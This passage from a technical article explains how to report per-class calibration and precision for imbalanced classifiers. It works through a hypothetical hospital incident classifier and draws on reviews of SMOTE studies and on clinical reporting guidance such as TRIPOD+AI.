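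They used one weight per class because a separate weight for every combination of case and class could overfit and would not scale. Labelling every pixel of 1,464 training images with one of 21 classes, for example, would take 5.5 billion such weights. On the long-tailed version of ImageNet, their method had the lowest overall ECE and the second-highest accuracy among the training methods compared. Overall ECE doesn't show whether the rare classes became better calibrated.

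It is also uncertain how much a special loss adds if the developer recalibrates the model afterwards. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-100 with the Brier score as its loss, and overall ECE fell from 8.6 to 5.5 points. Recalibration then reduced it to 2.7 points, but the same recalibration reduced the ECE of the network with standard training to 2.6.

### Language models used as classifiers

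Recent tests on language models mostly show large overall gains but provide little evidence about single classes. In 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues applied their rank-dependent temperature to a BERT model that sorted messages into 20 newsgroup topics. It reduced overall ECE from 5.8 points to 3.8, while temperature scaling reduced it to 5.4. The 20 topics are of broadly similar size, so the test does not show what would happen to a class that makes up 1% of the data.

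*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports a larger gain for RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, when classifying questions into ten topics. Histogram binning with the merged right-or-wrong question reduced overall ECE from 19.6 points to 0.6, while ordinary temperature scaling left it at 12.4. The merged question can reduce overall ECE this much even if the model remains overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others.

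Panchenko and colleagues measured class-wise error for DistilBERT, a small language model, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A separate temperature for each predicted class lowered overall ECE by 5% but raised class-wise error by 15%. The change in overall ECE was well within the variation between test runs, so the experiment doesn't support separate temperatures. Because it had only two classes, it also can't settle how they would work for a rare class among many.

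## What a per-class report should contain

The hospital model's overconfidence about class C shows up only when a report lists confidence next to precision for each label. Studies of imbalanced classes have seldom included this comparison. In a November 2026 review of 25 years of work on SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies they examined.

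AI systems read each study in full, following rules the researchers had written, and recorded every measure with its definition. The researchers also searched the full texts and supplements of all 76 papers in their collection for the Brier score, expected calibration error (ECE), calibration plots and reliability diagrams. No paper used any of these to evaluate a method, though one paper's algorithm used the Brier score to judge how hard an example was to classify. A second, blind reading of 15 studies also found none used for evaluation.

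The 76 papers are a hand-picked set of influential work, with a median of 179 citations. A database search that returned 22,426 records was used only to test how well this set covers the literature, so "none of 71" applies to prominent papers on new methods, not to the whole field. A random sample of ordinary applications shows a similar pattern. Of the 110 applications of SMOTE that the researchers could read in full, 92 reported accuracy and 2 assessed calibration.

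Leaving calibration out can change which method looks better. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with unaltered training data on 636 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm. SMOTE had the better *G-mean*, the geometric mean of the two classes' recalls and the most common measure in the 71 studies, in 83.5% of the combinations. But it worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 (74%).

### What the guidance asks for

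Guidance on clinical prediction models already covers much of what is missing. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist. Authors should name and justify every performance measure and plot, state the number of outcome events in each analysis, and report confidence intervals. If they corrected for class imbalance, they should say why and how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

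*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging such studies, including whether the test data were free of any correction for imbalance. In 46 of the 110 SMOTE applications, the results came from resampled test data.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues went through 32 performance measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They looked for two properties: that the measure is proper, and that it either leaves the costs of mistakes out entirely or accounts for them correctly. F1 was the only measure with neither. They regard four things as essential to report:

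- AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome

*Net benefit* is the number of correct alarms minus a weighted number of false ones, divided by the number of cases. The weight is the odds of the decision threshold.

The same researchers think class imbalance gets too much attention, because a class's rarity does not determine how serious a mistake about it is. That is a fair objection to weighting classes by rarity, but a per-class report is meant to tell someone who reads a label how far to trust it. The preprint *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* supports using precision rather than recall for this purpose, because nobody knows the true outcome yet when the prediction arrives.

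Van Calster and colleagues cover only yes/no outcomes, and neither checklist has an item on calibration for each predicted class. The hospital would have to apply their advice one class at a time.

### The report for the hospital's classifier

The table describes the constant-95% model on the 10,000 reports. The second column gives the group of reports behind each row.

| | Reports grouped by | A (routine) | B (equipment fault) | C (medication error) |
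|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | true class | 9,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Recall | true class | 99.0% | 62.2% | 30.0% |
| Predictions | label | 9,290 | 660 | 50 |
| Precision | label | 95.9% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| 95% interval for precision | label | 95.5% to 96.3% | 81.9% to 87.4% | 46.2% to 72.4% |
| Mean confidence | label | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Confidence minus precision | label | −0.9 points | +10.2 points | +35.0 points |

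The table shows that two in five C labels and about one in seven B labels are wrong, and that the classifier misses 70 of the 100 medication errors. Someone who knew only that accuracy and mean confidence were both 95.0% would expect one label in 20 to be wrong, whatever the label.

None of the three intervals contains 95%, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the gaps. Based on the intervals, the gap for A is at most 1.3 points, which hardly matters, while the gap for C is at least 22 points.

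The table does not show which labels the missed medication errors received, so the per-class report should also include the confusion matrix. The classifier labelled 50 of the missed errors A and 20 B. That is one in 186 of the reports labelled A and one in 33 of those labelled B, so staff looking for missed medication errors should start with the reports labelled B.

The hospital can calculate all of these figures from three stored values per report: the true class, the predicted label and the confidence. It can also check the other probabilities if it stores them.

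| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class on reports with another label | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| How often such reports belong to the class | 12.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Cases expected (sum of all probabilities for the class) | 8,843 | 861 | 296 |
| Cases observed | 9,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Observed divided by expected | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

Van Calster and colleagues prefer the last row, the *O:E ratio*, to the calibration intercept because it is easier to interpret. A ratio of 0.34 means that only about a third of the expected medication errors occurred.

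### Stating the formulas

A reader can't interpret an average without its formula, but Opitz found in his survey of contest papers that authors often leave it out. In 14 of the 71 studies they reviewed, Intharah and colleagues found at least one measure that was defined in a way that changed its meaning, or too unclearly for them to recover the definition. Two studies, for example, used "AUC" to mean balanced accuracy.

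Two others defined "average accuracy" as the mean of the one-vs-rest accuracies. For the hospital, that mean is 96.7%, higher than the accuracy of 95.0%, because a wrong label still counts as correct for every class it does not involve. The inflation grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes, a classifier that got half its labels wrong would have an "average accuracy" of 99%.

Reinke and colleagues describe how the organisers of a 2018 contest on finding cells in images redefined precision as hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. Influential later papers adopted this formula, which gives 25% instead of 60% for class C.

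The formula must also cover labels the classifier never uses. If the hospital's classifier gave the label A to the 50 reports it now labels C, precision for C would be zero divided by zero. Counting it as 0 gives a macro precision of 60.1%. Leaving C out of the average gives 90.2%, which is higher than the current 80.3%, even though the classifier would no longer find any medication errors.

### Class shares in the test data and in use

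Precision, and therefore the gap between confidence and precision, depends on the class shares in the test data. If the hospital tested its classifier on equal numbers of the three classes, both could change even if the classifier made mistakes within each class at the same rate as before.

| Test data | Precision, A | Precision, B | Precision, C | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares (90%, 9%, 1%) | 95.9% | 84.8% | 60.0% | 95.0% |
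| Equal shares | 53.3% | 74.9% | 96.1% | 95.0% |

On the balanced data, the medication-error label would look almost perfectly calibrated and the routine label very poorly calibrated, but neither would be true for the reports that staff read. A per-class report should therefore give the class shares in the test data and those expected in use. With the confusion matrix, readers elsewhere can redo the calculation for their own class shares. At a hospital where medication errors made up 5% of reports and routine ones 86%, precision for C would be about 88%, provided that the error rates within each class stayed the same.

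### Which calibration, and on which cases

A per-class report should define "calibration error", because the term alone is ambiguous. Lane counted 82 major calibration metrics and estimates that researchers have recently added about ten a year. On the same 10,000 reports, the constant-95% model's error can range from 0, if all labels are pooled, to 0.35, if the error is the largest gap for any label.

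A per-class report should include the definition of calibration tested, the binning method, and the weights for bins and classes. The hospital could write: "Top-label calibration, one bin per label, gaps listed separately, 10,000 reports with natural class shares." One bin per label is enough only because the model always reports the same confidence. If the confidences for C ranged from 50% to 99%, overconfidence and underconfidence could cancel within the bin, and the report would need a calibration plot for C with intervals.

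The authors must also identify the cases they used for recalibration. If the hospital replaced the 95% with each label's precision and then measured the gaps on the same reports, every gap would be zero by construction. If it fitted the correction on half of the reports and tested it on the other half, the precision for C would differ between the halves by about 11 points on average from chance alone, so a remaining gap of that size would not show that the correction had failed.

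### Thousands of classes

A table with 8,000 rows is too long to read, so authors can publish it as a data file and print a summary, combining classes only after calculating the results for each one. They can group the classes by number of training cases and, for each group, report the number of classes, how many of them the classifier never predicted, the median gap between confidence and precision, and the range that contains the middle 80% of the gaps. The gaps need to keep their signs, because overconfident and underconfident classes would otherwise look alike.

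Reinke and colleagues warn that a box plot alone can hide clusters and recommend plotting the individual values over it. With one dot per class, a few badly calibrated classes stay visible.

The summary should also name the worst classes, but choosing them by the largest gap mostly picks classes whose gaps are large by chance. If a classifier had 1,000 perfectly calibrated classes, each with 50 predictions at 60% confidence, the largest gap among them would typically exceed 20 points. It is safer to rank classes by the smallest gap that their intervals allow, which is about 23 points for C and 8 for B in the hospital example. Another option is to pick the worst classes on one half of the test data and report their gaps on the other half.

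### Classes with few cases

The report should include per-class figures even for small classes, because the intervals show how noisy those figures are. If six of ten predictions of a class are right, the interval for precision runs from 31% to 83%. If five of five are right, it runs from 57% to 100%, which is consistent with a stated confidence of 95% but also with one of 60%.

If a class has fewer examples than some minimum, its row should show the counts and the words "too few to judge". Leaving out the row would be worse, because a reader could assume the missing class had passed. Whoever writes the report should fix the minimum before seeing the results, so they can't apply it only to classes that look bad.

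Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. The hospital's 100 medication errors are at the bottom of that range, and its calibration check for the label C uses 50 reports.

The intervals also assume that the cases are independent. Reinke and colleagues show how one patient with many images can dominate an average. If the 50 reports labelled C described only ten incidents, each reported by five people with the same outcome, they would carry the information of ten cases, and the interval would again be 31% to 83% instead of 46% to 72%.

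### One number for choosing a model

People who compare many models need a single score, which a table does not provide. Van Calster and colleagues find overall scores less informative than separate figures for discrimination and calibration, but consider strictly proper overall scores useful for comparing models on the same data.

Their recalibration of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, shows how accuracy and F1 can favour a miscalibrated model. Recalibration improved every strictly proper score, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold became markedly worse. The original probabilities were too low, so correcting them evidently put more women above the threshold, which found more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

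For the hospital, the score beside the table could be the Brier score summed over the classes, which runs from 0 to 2. It is 0.0963 for the constant-95% model and 0.182 for a forecast that always gives the class shares. The *scaled Brier score* is 1 minus the model's score divided by the class-share forecast's score, which gives 0.47 here. A scaled score of 0 means no better than the class shares, and 1 means perfect. The one-vs-rest scaled scores are 0.50 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.08 for C.

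Suppose a second model assigns the same labels but replaces the first model's probabilities with the class frequencies observed among reports given each label. Its accuracy is also 95.0%, but its Brier score is better at 0.0935, which is slightly optimistic because the frequencies come from the same reports. The improvement is only 3%, and it doesn't show that the confidence for C has fallen from 95% to 60%. If the hospital is mainly concerned about medication errors, it can state in advance that it will choose by the scaled score for C, which rises from 0.08 to 0.18.
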